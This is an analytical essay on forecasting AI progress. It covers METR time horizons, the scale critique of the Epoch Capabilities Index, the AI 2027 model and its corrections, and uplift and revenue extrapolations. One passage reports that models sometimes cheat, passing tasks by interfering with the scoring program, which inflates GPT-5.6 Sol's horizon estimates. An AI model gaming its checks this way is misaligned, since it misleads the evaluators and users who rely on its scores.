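METR's measurements have the opposite problem for the best models, which succeed at nearly everything in the suite. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228, and increased the number of tasks of at least eight hours from 14 to 31. Under the old suite, the upper end of the confidence interval for Opus 4.5 was about 21 hours, or 4.4 times the central estimate. The new suite reduced that ratio to 2.3.

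The central estimates also changed. GPT-5's horizon rose from 137 minutes to 214, mainly because of the new tasks and random variation between runs. Opus 4.5's rose from 289 to 320. In March, METR removed a penalty it had mistakenly included in its curve-fitting, and the Opus 4.5 estimate fell to about 293. A forecaster who combines values from different versions can easily mistake a revision for progress, so all the points on a trend line should come from the same version.

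METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the new suite, with its extra tasks, as nearly saturated. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours that month. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it put a notice on its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In early September, the page still used the January suite, and its newest measurement was the one from May.

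Human timings are also least reliable for long tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a 2026 essay, points out that there are few such tasks and that their lengths are more often guessed than measured. Even the measured times are doubtful, because METR counts only successful attempts, and fewer than half of the contractors' attempts at many long tasks succeeded. People who would have needed the longest may have given up. Kwa and colleagues therefore think the suite understates the length of these tasks, and so the ability of models that complete them.

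The researchers also applied their formula to the contractors, who could work for up to eight hours on a task, and got a 50% horizon of only 1.5 hours. If that figure is taken literally, OpenAI's o3 had already overtaken skilled professionals in April 2025, with a horizon of 110 minutes. The researchers attribute the contractors' low figure to the pay scheme, which rewarded people for guessing quickly or abandoning a hard task to start another.

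How long a task takes also depends on how well the person knows the code. When contractors attempted small jobs from METR's own code, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. One repair took a staff member 5 minutes and a contractor 81 minutes. A "one-hour task" is therefore one that takes a capable newcomer an hour, and it would take someone who knows the project much less time.

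Another problem is that models sometimes cheat, getting a passing score without doing the task, for instance by interfering with the scoring program. In June 2026, METR reported a horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol of 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated. It got the lowest figure by counting those runs as failures. METR doesn't consider any of these estimates robust.

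The highest figure is about 25 times the lowest, a gap of 4.6 doublings. If horizons double every four months, that is about a year and a half of progress. It would be wrong to average the figures. Counting cheating as failure makes sense if the forecaster wants to know how much work a user could have relied on, but a model that cheated might have been able to do the task without cheating. The 11-hour figure is therefore better evidence about usable work than about the most the model can do.

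### Do the scales have equal steps?

Progress looks like a fairly straight line on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but like a sharply rising curve on a chart of time horizons in hours. In August 2026, a critic of both measures argued that the two charts are essentially the same picture with different vertical axes, and that neither shows how fast AI ability is really growing.

The criticism is that ten points on an exam or a capability index may not always represent the same amount of ability, whereas a rise of 10°C is the same increase in temperature anywhere on the scale. The scores can still rank models, but they may not measure how much better one is than another. A claim that progress has accelerated compares the sizes of gains, so it fails if equal gains in score don't represent equal gains in ability.

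The index's S-shaped formula determines the sizes of its steps. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, it treats a rise from 27% to 50% as one unit and a rise from 50% to 88% as two. Other curves would fit the scores about as well and give somewhat different steps. The critic concedes that the choice of curve makes little difference to the overall picture, but thinks the index makes a much bigger assumption in giving every benchmark a curve of the same shape. Without that assumption, the scores provide only a ranking.

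An early version of the index also made the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 about twice as large as the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4, an odd result because many people had found the earlier jump more impressive. Epoch AI suggested that it had too little data on the older models, or that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 had made the later change feel smaller. The critic gave a simpler explanation, that nothing in the method ensures that equal distances on the index are equally impressive.

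Time horizons have a real unit and a real zero, but treating them as amounts of ability leads to strange conclusions. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719. Measured in minutes, that single update was a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. The critic suggests taking the logarithm, because the time people need seems to grow exponentially as a task gets harder for them. The logarithm of the horizon rises in a nearly straight line, like the index.

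*How to game the METR plot* makes a related complaint, that once METR assumes an S-shaped curve, a model that solves one more task is almost certain to continue the exponential trend. This overstates the effect of the curve, which only converts scores into horizons. It doesn't affect how quickly new models' scores rise, so the trend would go flat if models stopped improving. The complaint is tempting because, by the critic's figures, each extra six percentage points on METR's suite correspond to about one doubling of the horizon.

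#### One artefact in two scales

Both measures show faster progress from about 2024, and forecasters often treat the two results as independent evidence. The critic thinks both measures could share a flaw.

Around the time reasoning models arrived, researchers released many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the areas where these models do best. Adding those benchmarks to the index may have tilted it towards the new models' strengths. The newer benchmarks also have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average, so the same improvement in a model produces a larger rise in its score. The fitting procedure is supposed to correct for steepness, but can do so only if the common S-shape is right.

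METR's suite similarly combines two kinds of task. Older models scored mainly on the single-step tasks, while newer models score on the longer ones. Progress on the suite speeds up at a score of around 25%, which is roughly the share of the score that comes from single-step tasks.

An invented example shows how this could create an acceleration. Suppose that a long task consists of 50 steps and a model fails if it gets any of them wrong:

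| Reliability on each step | Score on single-step tasks | Score on 50-step tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 8% |
| 97% | 97% | 22% |
| 99% | 99% | 61% |

The same two-point improvement in the model looks slow on single-step tasks and rapid on 50-step tasks. If the test shifts from single-step to 50-step tasks partway through, steady improvement will look like acceleration.

The evidence for this is mixed. Epoch AI compared its index with three other series and found the 2024 acceleration in two of them, a set of mathematics benchmarks and METR's horizons. It found none in WeirdML, a machine-learning benchmark with a gentler slope. The WeirdML result fits the critic's account, but one benchmark isn't enough to confirm it. The critic also admits that the same data fit a real acceleration that the index measured correctly.

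METR's results suggest that the join doesn't explain all of the later speed-up, and that some of it happened within the longer tasks. If the join explained all of it, growth on the longer tasks alone should have been fast all along. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons on those tasks grew about 20% faster in 2023–2025 than the full series had since 2019. Over the full suite, the models of 2024 implied growth about 45% faster than the long-run trend. All of these rates come from only a few models.

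#### The replies

Some readers thought the critic was asking for too much. One pointed out that very different tests agree about which models are better, and that the index and the time horizons are closely correlated. The critic accepted this as evidence that general ability exists and that models can be ranked by it, but not as evidence about the size of the gaps between them, since two measures with the same uneven scale would also agree with each other.

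Another reader objected that time horizons form straight lines on a logarithmic scale. The critic replied that plotting them that way doesn't show whether ability is proportional to the horizon or to its logarithm.

The most practical reply was to ask whether any measure of AI had failed to improve. If they are all rising, the exact shape of each curve may not matter for most purposes. One participant offered writing as a counterexample, because measures such as grammar and vocabulary had improved while the writing itself hadn't. Another thought that the largest models did write a little better, and that companies cared more about code and mathematics. But the shape of the curve does matter for forecasting a date, which requires knowing how much further the measure must rise and how fast it will do so.

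Another comment questioned the comparison with temperature. Water warms by equal steps until it reaches 100°C, and then it boils. Similarly, even a perfect scale of ability wouldn't show in advance which point on it matters.

### What a forecaster can still conclude

Rankings are still valid despite the criticism. A model that is well ahead on the index and on time horizons is almost certainly more capable at the kinds of work those tests cover. Large differences are also more reliable than small ones, because no reasonable choice of curve would make the progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5 smaller than the progress from one minor update to the next.

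A forecaster can also extrapolate a measure without assuming that its steps are equal, as long as the target is in the same unit. Suppose the target is a time horizon of 160 hours, the present value is 10 hours and the horizon doubles every six months. The target is four doublings away, so the forecast is two years. If the forecaster relabels the vertical axis with logarithms, the trend and the target move together and the forecast is still two years. The forecast does depend on the trend continuing. The forecaster also needs a good reason for choosing 160 hours, which is a harder problem.

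The criticism is more serious for targets such as "two more jumps like the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5". Ho and colleagues use such comparisons to make their scale easier to understand, but concede that people's intuitions about these jumps are vague. If the steps aren't equal, nobody can work out what a model two jumps ahead could do.

Claims of acceleration need a separate check on a fixed set of tasks that both older and newer models have attempted, with scores well away from 0% and 100%. METR's finding of an acceleration in Anthropic's internal index needs this check too, because it compares slopes on the same kind of scale. The confidence interval accounts for statistical noise but not for uneven steps in the scale. The case for some acceleration at Anthropic also rests on staff interviews and other evidence that METR collected there, which don't depend on the index.

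A forecaster fitting the trend should enter "at least 16 hours" as a lower limit for models beyond the range of METR's suite. Leaving those models out would bias the trend towards slow progress, because they are the most capable. Entering exactly 16 hours would be just as misleading, because every later model would appear to have made no progress.

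## Turning a trend in task length into a date

To turn METR's time horizons into a date, a forecaster has to decide what drives the trend, what shape the curve has, and how long a task AI must be able to complete for the milestone to count as reached. The simplest method is to count the doublings between the present horizon and the target, and assume that each takes the same amount of calendar time.

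The table starts from an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours in May 2026. Horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and about every four months towards the end of that period, so the table shows both rates.

| Target for the 80% horizon | Doublings needed | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One work month (167 hours) | 5.8 | April 2028 | September 2029 |
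| One work year (2,000 hours) | 9.3 | June 2029 | October 2031 |
| Three work years (6,000 hours) | 10.9 | January 2030 | September 2032 |

The choice of pace changes the date by 17 months for the easiest target and 33 months for the hardest. The choice of target changes it by 21 months at the faster pace and 36 months at the slower one. The date also depends on the success rate used to measure the horizon. METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and starting from 16 hours makes the date for a work month 10 to 17 months earlier.

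The grid treats every doubling as equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) tests this by refitting METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. METR's method assumes that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time people need. A curve whose shape was determined by the data predicted held-out results better, and it showed difficulty barely rising between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Claude Opus 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, so a doubling time fitted to 80% horizons up to that point is based partly on the range where difficulty barely rises, and may be too short for later doublings. Newer data can't settle this yet, because METR's chart ends with Mythos Preview in May 2026.

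### Calendar time or compute

Sarma and colleagues note that extending trends by date has worked reasonably well in neighbouring fields, with Moore's law as the usual example. They expect AI agents to manage week-long projects by the late 2020s if task length keeps doubling every seven months, and as early as late 2026 or early 2027 if the recent acceleration continues. Mythos Preview's 16-hour time horizon was 1.3 doublings short of a 40-hour week, which fits the earlier dates, but METR's tasks can't reliably measure horizons that long.

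A trend over calendar time can't account for changes in what developers put into AI, so Lifland's group uses effective compute instead, as he explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview from August 2026. He says inputs such as research staff, investment and chips can't keep growing at their recent pace.

Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker worked out what a slowdown in compute would do in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, from November 2025. They start by assuming that the horizon depends only on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. It follows that:

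growth of horizon = γ × (growth of training compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency)

Here γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. For algorithmic efficiency, *A*, they borrow a standard equation from the economics of research, with the compute spent on experiments, *E*, as the only input:

rate of improvement in *A* ∝ *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

A larger β means that new ideas get harder to find more quickly as algorithms improve, and a larger λ means that extra experiments help more. Dividing both sides by *A* shows that the growth rate of *A* is proportional to *E*^λ / *A*^β. That rate can stay constant only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, which happens when *A* grows λ/β times as fast as *E*. The researchers calculate that algorithmic progress settles at this rate within months. If training and experiment compute also grow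 at the same rate as each other, the result is:

growth of horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

Horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so γ must have been constant over that period. If γ stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute also halves that of horizons, so a doubling time of seven months becomes fourteen. The researchers estimate γ at 0.454 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. These values imply that horizons grow about 0.89 times as fast as compute, which is close to OpenAI's actual record.

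For future compute, they used OpenAI's own spending forecasts, in which growth slows from about 2028. Models then reach a 50% horizon of one month in 2033 instead of 2029, and an 80% horizon of one month seven years later than the simple trend implies. The delay is longer at 80% because those horizons start further from one month, so more of their doublings happen after the slowdown.

In the grid, too, a slowdown delays longer horizons more than shorter ones. Suppose horizons double every 7 months until the end of 2028 and every 14 months after that. AI then reaches a horizon of one work month in mid-2030 instead of September 2029, and three work years in mid-2036 instead of September 2032. If the doubling time is instead 4 months and then 8, AI reaches one work month before the slowdown begins, and three work years is delayed by only about a year.

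The researchers used the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families to test whether γ is constant. Models within each family differ in size but share training methods. A single value of γ fitted both families fairly well over about four orders of magnitude of compute. But they estimated the Qwen horizons from other benchmarks, and gains levelled off somewhat among the largest models. When they let γ fall as compute grows, the delay for a one-week horizon rose from two years to seven.

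Their assumption about research labour is harder to defend. Adding human researchers to the model changes little, since halving the growth of compute would still cut the growth of horizons by about 45%. But in the model, AI cannot speed up its own development without more chips. METR's assessment of Anthropic gives a reason to doubt this, because it found that faster compute scaling did not explain the recent acceleration. Horizons have also grown faster since 2024 without a matching change in the growth of training compute. The predicted delays are therefore most relevant to forecasters who expect AI to contribute little to AI research before compute growth slows.

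### Whether each doubling gets easier

Growth is superexponential if each doubling takes less time, or less compute, than the one before. The AI Futures Project assumes that each doubling takes a fixed fraction, *d*, of the effective compute that the previous one took. If effective compute grows steadily, the same fraction applies to time. When the first doubling takes τ months:

months for *n* doublings = τ × (1 − *d*ⁿ) / (1 − *d*)

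If *d* is below 1, this total never exceeds τ / (1 − *d*), no matter how many doublings the target requires, so the horizon becomes infinite on a definite date. This result comes from the particular formula. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that superexponential growth doesn't have to reach infinity on a definite date.

The next table repeats the grid with a *d* of 0.92, the group's median estimate for its December 2025 model. It adds a target of 125 work years, which appears in the dispute over that model.

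| Target for the 80% horizon | First doubling takes 4 months | First doubling takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One work month | December 2027 | February 2029 |
| One work year | August 2028 | April 2030 |
| Three work years | November 2028 | September 2030 |
| 125 work years | June 2029 | October 2031 |
| Infinite | July 2030 | August 2033 |

At the slower starting pace, the forecast date for tasks that take three work years is two years earlier than on the plain exponential. The choice of target also matters less, since raising it from 3 work years to 125 adds 13 months, compared with 38 months on the exponential.

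The group argues for superexponential growth in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, mainly on the grounds that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. METR's researchers make the same argument. An exponential never becomes infinite, so if developers can build such an AI with a finite amount of effective compute, growth in the horizon has to become superexponential at some point. The AI's 80% horizon would be infinite even if it sometimes failed, as long as its success rate levelled off above 80% as tasks got longer.

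The group also argues that getting from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly takes more specialised knowledge, while getting from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly takes getting better at planning and correcting mistakes. An AI would use those skills throughout every long project, so improving them should help with many long tasks at once.

titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, doubts this. A pseudonymous blogger and computational physicist, titotal thinks an amateur could do a week-long programming job by following tutorials and copying code, while a year-long job needs someone with years of experience. Language models learn from examples, and there are far more examples of short tasks than of long ones.

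The argument from infinite horizons is sound if AI will eventually beat people at everything, but it doesn't show when the curve bends. Horizons could grow exponentially for another decade first. Lifland thinks a sudden jump to infinity is unlikely, so the bend should show up well before horizons become infinite. In the AXRP interview, he predicted that success rates would fall less steeply with task length as AI got better at long projects, but said this didn't seem to be happening yet.

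Lifland's estimate of *d* is mostly intuition. He judged how much harder some increases in task length were than others, without looking at what his answers would imply. Comparing the step from 1 to 4 hours with the step from 1 to 4 weeks gave a *d* of about 0.93, but comparing 1 to 4 weeks with 1 to 4 years gave about 0.7. The group chose 0.92, partly because 0.7 fits the past badly. In the grid, with a first doubling of 7 months, using 0.95 instead of 0.92 delays reaching a horizon of three work years by only eight months, to May 2031, but delays reaching an infinite horizon from 2033 to 2038.

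In December 2025, Kokotajlo mostly rejected the idea that the faster growth since 2024 was the start of the bend, because other benchmarks that nobody expects to grow superexponentially had sped up too. He thought a more likely cause was that companies had rapidly expanded reinforcement learning. They couldn't keep doing that once it took up most of their training compute, so he expected growth to slow soon. METR's next measurements showed no slowdown, with the 50% horizon more than doubling in the few months between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

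Kokotajlo also tried a plain exponential in his version of *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*. This moved the arrival of the Automated Coder to 2034, five years later than with his usual settings. When he also used the recent doubling time of about four months, the arrival moved to 2030. The curve's shape therefore matters much less if the recent pace continues.

### The AI 2027 model and its critics

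People had been arguing about superexponential growth since April 2025, when the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development during that year. Its model forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that could match a company's coding staff even if the company had 30 times as many coders, all as good as its best one and working 30 times as fast. The model started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Lifland gave a 45% chance to exponential growth, 45% to superexponential growth with a *d* of 0.9, and 10% to growth slower than exponential. The model then moved the forecast date earlier to account for AI's help with research.

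The group had described its superexponential curve only in words, so titotal worked out the equation. With *t* in months and the group's settings, it is:

horizon = 15 minutes × (1 − 0.1*t* / 4.5)^(−6.58)

After 45 months, the bracket reaches zero and the horizon becomes infinite. The formula doesn't work for later dates, and when titotal used it to calculate the horizon in 2030, the answer was a complex number. The 45-month figure doesn't depend on the starting horizon or the target.

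A commenter argued that the whole model barely responded to the length of task AI could already do. The superexponential runs were nearly half of the total and could never take longer than ten times the first doubling time, so they largely determined the median. The model's allowance for faster research shortened the forecasts further. titotal reports that when a Reddit user changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the median moved only to 2035. Getting from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes takes about 36 doublings, or more than 13 years at 4.5 months each.

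Lifland first replied that medians ranging from 2027 to 2035 were very different results, but he later agreed that the model behaved unreasonably when the starting horizon was very low. In a fuller answer, the group said that anyone who lowers the present horizon should also lengthen the present doubling time, because the difficulty of a doubling depends on how capable AI already is. Under that rule, starting from 15 nanoseconds would delay the superexponential forecast by about 160 years. If the true horizon had been 7.5 minutes, which is a realistic error, the rule would add only one extra doubling of five months. The rule fixes the curve's logic, but users of the original program had to change both numbers themselves.

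The past data couldn't determine the shape of the curve either. titotal fitted two superexponential curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's 11 data points, and they fitted about equally well. One, the group's formula, gave an infinite horizon by 2030, while the other, whose growth rate rose steadily, put the 2030 horizon at a few months. The group agreed with this criticism.

Running the model backwards exposed a programming error, because the results implied that AI tools had slowed research in 2022 to about 0.6 times its speed without them. In the program, AI made research 1.1 times as fast at the start and 8.5 times as fast once the superhuman coder arrived. For the halfway point, the program used the geometric mean of those two numbers, which is 3.06. Lifland had meant to take the geometric mean of only the gains, 0.1 and 7.5, and then add 1, which gives 1.87. Correcting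 the error made the median date nine months later.

The group made further changes in response to titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, and made a few small ones of its own. All the corrections together moved Lifland's median for the superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029, nearly doubling the median wait from the model's publication, and cut the chance of its arrival by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%.

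titotal thinks people shouldn't base major decisions on a model with so little theoretical or empirical support. The group replies that people have to make such decisions anyway, and that a flawed model combined with judgement is better than judgement alone. The corrections support both sides to some extent. They show that the original date was fragile, but outsiders could find the mistakes only because the group had published its program.

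The group also published a chart of rising horizons that the model hadn't produced. Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander, another co-author, cited new METR results that fell near the chart's curve as early support for the forecast. The group later apologised for a bug in the chart. The model's central path was lower than the published curve in 2025, so the group argued that the same results would have looked like stronger evidence that AI was arriving soon if the chart had been correct. Forecasters can avoid this problem by comparing new data with curves that the model produced.

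The December 2025 model corrected a bigger mistake, the original's assumption that if AI doubled the speed of research, algorithms would keep improving twice as fast indefinitely. In practice, each improvement makes the next one harder to find. With median settings and superexponential growth, the forecast date for the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 in the old model to December 2031 in the new one. About two of those five years came from modelling a smaller effect of AI on research before coding is fully automated. Revised parameters, slower projected growth in compute and staff, and including the compute that experiments need each added about a year. The group says these improvements to its modelling changed its views more than new evidence about AI did.

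### How long a horizon an Automated Coder needs

In the December 2025 model, horizons have only one purpose, which is to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires. One of the developers explained the method in the discussion of *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*:

1. The model simulates AI progress with people doing all the research. This converts the release dates on METR's chart into amounts of effective compute.
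2. It extends the trend of horizons against effective compute until the horizon reaches the target. The effective compute at that point is the requirement for an Automated Coder.
3. It assumes that AI can do 100% of coding tasks at that level, and fits an S-shaped curve for the share it can do at lower levels, using an estimate of today's coding uplift.
4. It then simulates progress again with AI doing its share of the coding, and records when effective compute reaches the requirement.

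AI's help grows slowly at first because the model treats coding tasks as poor substitutes for one another, so the work people still do limits total output. Under the default settings listed by a reader who met the developers, coding output would rise 2.8-fold if AI did half of all coding tasks instantly and people concentrated on the other half. The model then takes roughly the square root, because adding coders in parallel brings diminishing returns, and the gain falls to 1.7-fold. Automating 90% of tasks gives a 5.6-fold gain. The overall speed-up in research is smaller still, since experiments also need computing power.

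The target horizon in the second step is largely a guess. For AI 2027, Lifland used 10 years and his colleague Nikola Jurkovic used 1.5 months. In the December 2025 discussion, the same reader objected to targets of 3 years and 125 years, calling them "complete overkill" for the point where coding stops being the main bottleneck. The reader also asked what a three-year horizon means. It might describe an AI that can replace a person on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or one that needs less feedback than a person would.

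One developer thought a target of about 130 years might be reasonable. Kokotajlo agreed with the reader that 125 years was too high. He had set his own target lower, and he cut it again in 2026. Another commenter defended very long targets as a rough allowance for tacit knowledge, the unwritten things employees know about their company's code and habits.

METR's timings give some support for a generous target. Its contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its own staff on the same repairs, so a month of work for an experienced employee could correspond to 5 to 18 months on METR's scale. That adds 2.3 to 4.2 doublings, or between 9 and 29 months on the plain exponential. This justifies a target of around a work year, but not 125 years, for an AI that has to handle month-long projects.

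The range from 1.5 work months to 125 work years spans a factor of 1,000. If every doubling takes the same time, moving from one end of the range to the other changes the date by 40 to 70 months, depending on the pace. If each doubling takes 8% less time than the last, it changes the date by 17 to 29 months.

A forecaster also can't choose the target independently of the curve's shape. Kokotajlo defines a horizon as the length of coding task beyond which a company would do better to hire a person. On that definition, an AI whose horizon grows exponentially would always lose to people on long enough projects, so he thinks anyone who insists on an exponential must define the horizon differently, and possibly change the target. He kept the old target for his 2034 date, but wasn't sure it was right. If an exponential calls for a lower target, switching to an exponential delays the Automated Coder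 by less than five years.

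## Using evidence from real work, revenue and AI research

The AI Futures Project says its time-horizon method has "huge weaknesses", including the two disputed choices of the target and the shape of the curve. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) therefore added two inputs from AI in use, coding uplift and revenue, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They prefer coding uplift because they have a much better idea of what it would be when an Automated Coder arrives than of what revenue would be.

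### Extrapolating coding uplift

An uplift of 1x means that AI makes no difference. The group therefore extrapolates the gain, which is uplift minus 1, and assumes that it doubles at a steady pace:

months remaining = doubling time × log₂((target uplift − 1) / (present uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates in August 2026 were a present uplift of 2x, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20x for an Automated Coder. The gain, which is the uplift minus 1, has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The table shows the results of changing one of his estimates at a time.

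| Estimate changed | Months from August 2026 | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Present uplift 1.04x | 44 | April 2030 |
| Present uplift 4x | 13 | September 2027 |
| Gain doubles every 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Target 10x | 16 | December 2027 |
| Target 32x | 25 | September 2028 |

The 32x figure is the median in the group's full model. Kokotajlo lowered it because the model doesn't account for AI being able to do coding tasks less efficiently than people. Choosing between 10x and 32x moves the date by only nine months, whereas the range of time-horizon targets moved it by 40 to 70 months on a plain exponential. The weak point is now the estimate of present capability, because 1.04x and 4x both come from real attempts to measure uplift and give dates 31 months apart.

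Coding uplift can also be measured in two units. A parallel uplift of 2x means that having AI is like having twice as many engineers, while a serial uplift of 2x means that it is like having each engineer work twice as fast. The group's model converts parallel uplift to serial uplift by taking the square root.

That model's median parallel uplift for the start of 2026 was 1.6x. If the gain above 1x doubles every five months, uplift reaches 10x after 19.5 months, in August 2027. But if the 10x target means engineers working ten times as fast, parallel uplift has to reach 100x, which takes 37 months, until January 2029.

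The doubling time needs to be in the same unit as the two uplifts. An increase from 1.6x to 10x is an increase from 1.26x to 3.16x in serial terms, and applying a five-month doubling time to the serial figures would give 15 months instead of 19.5.

One of the model's developers later corrected the 1.6x figure to 1.8x. The corrected figure agrees fairly well with *My picture of the present in AI*, which puts the serial speed-up of research engineering at about 1.4x at the start of 2026, or roughly 2x in parallel terms. The August update calls its 2x a speed-up factor, which sounds like a serial speed-up.

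### What trials and surveys measure

People are bad at judging their own uplift. In a 2025 trial, METR had 16 experienced developers do 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and randomly chose whether they could use AI on each one. The developers took 19% longer with AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. The group's formula can't take an uplift below 1x, because the gain is negative.

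AI tools have improved a great deal since then. In its follow-up, METR found an uplift of 1.04x to 1.2x, but thought the true figure was higher because some developers had declined to take part. Kokotajlo treats 1.04x as roughly a lower bound.

The 4x is the geometric mean of the answers to a survey of Anthropic's staff in April 2026. METR doesn't trust this kind of survey much. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the report's staff survey was weak evidence about risk because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and poorly framed, and, in METR's experience, people answer such questions badly.

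The trend in such answers may be more useful than their level. According to Lifland and colleagues, the uplift that Anthropic's staff reported rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. The gain above 1x therefore grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. The group lengthened this doubling time to 3.5 months because the newest model, Mythos Preview, was above the company's usual trend. Kokotajlo lengthened it to 5 months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought the growth was slower.

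If staff always report twice the true gain, the estimated doubling time is still correct. If they were accurate at first but were reporting twice the true gain by the end, perhaps because they had become more enthusiastic, the true gain would still have doubled every 2.7 months. Exaggeration would therefore have to grow very quickly to account for the trend, although it could easily make the estimate of the present level wrong.

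Counting code avoids relying on people's impressions but can overstate productivity gains. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the typical engineer at the company merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain" because the measure ignores quality. A forecaster who used 8x as the present uplift would expect an Automated Coder in March 2027, more than a year earlier than Kokotajlo's estimates imply.

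AI also changes which tasks people do. *My picture of the present in AI* attributes part of the speed-up to engineers moving to work where AI helps more. An engineer may truthfully report doing today's tasks four times as fast, even though some of those tasks weren't worth doing before AI made them quicker. This would help explain why developers in METR's survey reported a much larger gain in speed than in the value of their work.

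### Extrapolating revenue

Revenue doesn't depend on people's opinions of their own productivity, but it can still understate or overstate how much AI is worth to customers. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, thinks it more likely understates this value, because competition from open-source models holds prices down.

The AI Futures Project's six-year path from $20 billion in late 2025 to $100 trillion assumes that revenue grows 4.1-fold in the last year, as in the first, which would take it from $24 trillion to $100 trillion. World GDP last year was $118 trillion, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. The AI companies' sales would equal 85% of that, although the comparison is loose because sales, unlike GDP, include money that a company passes on to its suppliers.

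So far, revenue has grown faster than this. If the $20 billion was a yearly rate at the end of 2025, the calculation implies sales of about $27 billion over the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic alone reported $33.2 billion for those months, and its revenue in the latest quarter was up about twelvefold from a year earlier, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

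Todd found that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, leaving out Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, then at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026. If revenue kept growing eightfold a year, it would reach $100 trillion in early 2030.

But some of that apparent acceleration came from Anthropic's rising share of the total, since Anthropic had been growing tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold. If one company earns $9 billion and triples every year, while another earns $1 billion and grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 3.7-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.9-fold in the third, although neither company has accelerated. As Todd says, the important question is whether Anthropic can keep up its pace once it makes up most of the total.

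Ege Erdil, who doubts that forecasters can learn much about the long run from present ability, has also argued on economic grounds that full automation is decades away. In 2025, he thought it would be about twenty years before AI did all the work that people can do remotely. He expects growth to slow as it starts to require enormous numbers of chips, power stations and factories. He also doubts that AI can get around this limit by improving its own algorithms, because testing new ideas takes computing power too. When AI does most but not all of a job, the remaining tasks also limit output.

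Even a mild slowdown greatly changes the revenue forecast. In the next table, growth starts at 4.1-fold and its logarithm shrinks by a fixed percentage each year. With a 10% reduction, for example, growth is 4.1-fold in the first year, 3.6-fold in the second and 3.1-fold in the third.

| Yearly reduction in growth | Years to $100 trillion | Date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 | End of 2031 |
| 10% | 8.8 | Late 2034 |
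| 15% | 14.5 | Mid-2040 |
| 20% | Never | Revenue levels off near $23 trillion |

The record since 2024 shows no sign of a slowdown, but AI revenue was tiny compared with the economy during that period. The physical costs Erdil has in mind are already large. Observer reports that Anthropic has committed to $900.9 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027. That $70.7 billion is more than twice what the company earned in the first nine months of 2026.

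Erdil's argument is weaker for a milestone such as the Automated Coder. An AI company could replace its programmers long before AI revenue approached $100 trillion, so the slowdown might come too late to delay that milestone. His doubt about algorithms matters more here, and METR's work at Anthropic is directly relevant to it.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR assessed Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and holding about 15 interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

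In an account quoted at length in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR says it had access to benchmark scores for unreleased models, staff surveys, and records of algorithmic efficiency, training compute, headcounts, and spending on AI agents. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is the 1.9-fold acceleration in Anthropic's internal capability index.

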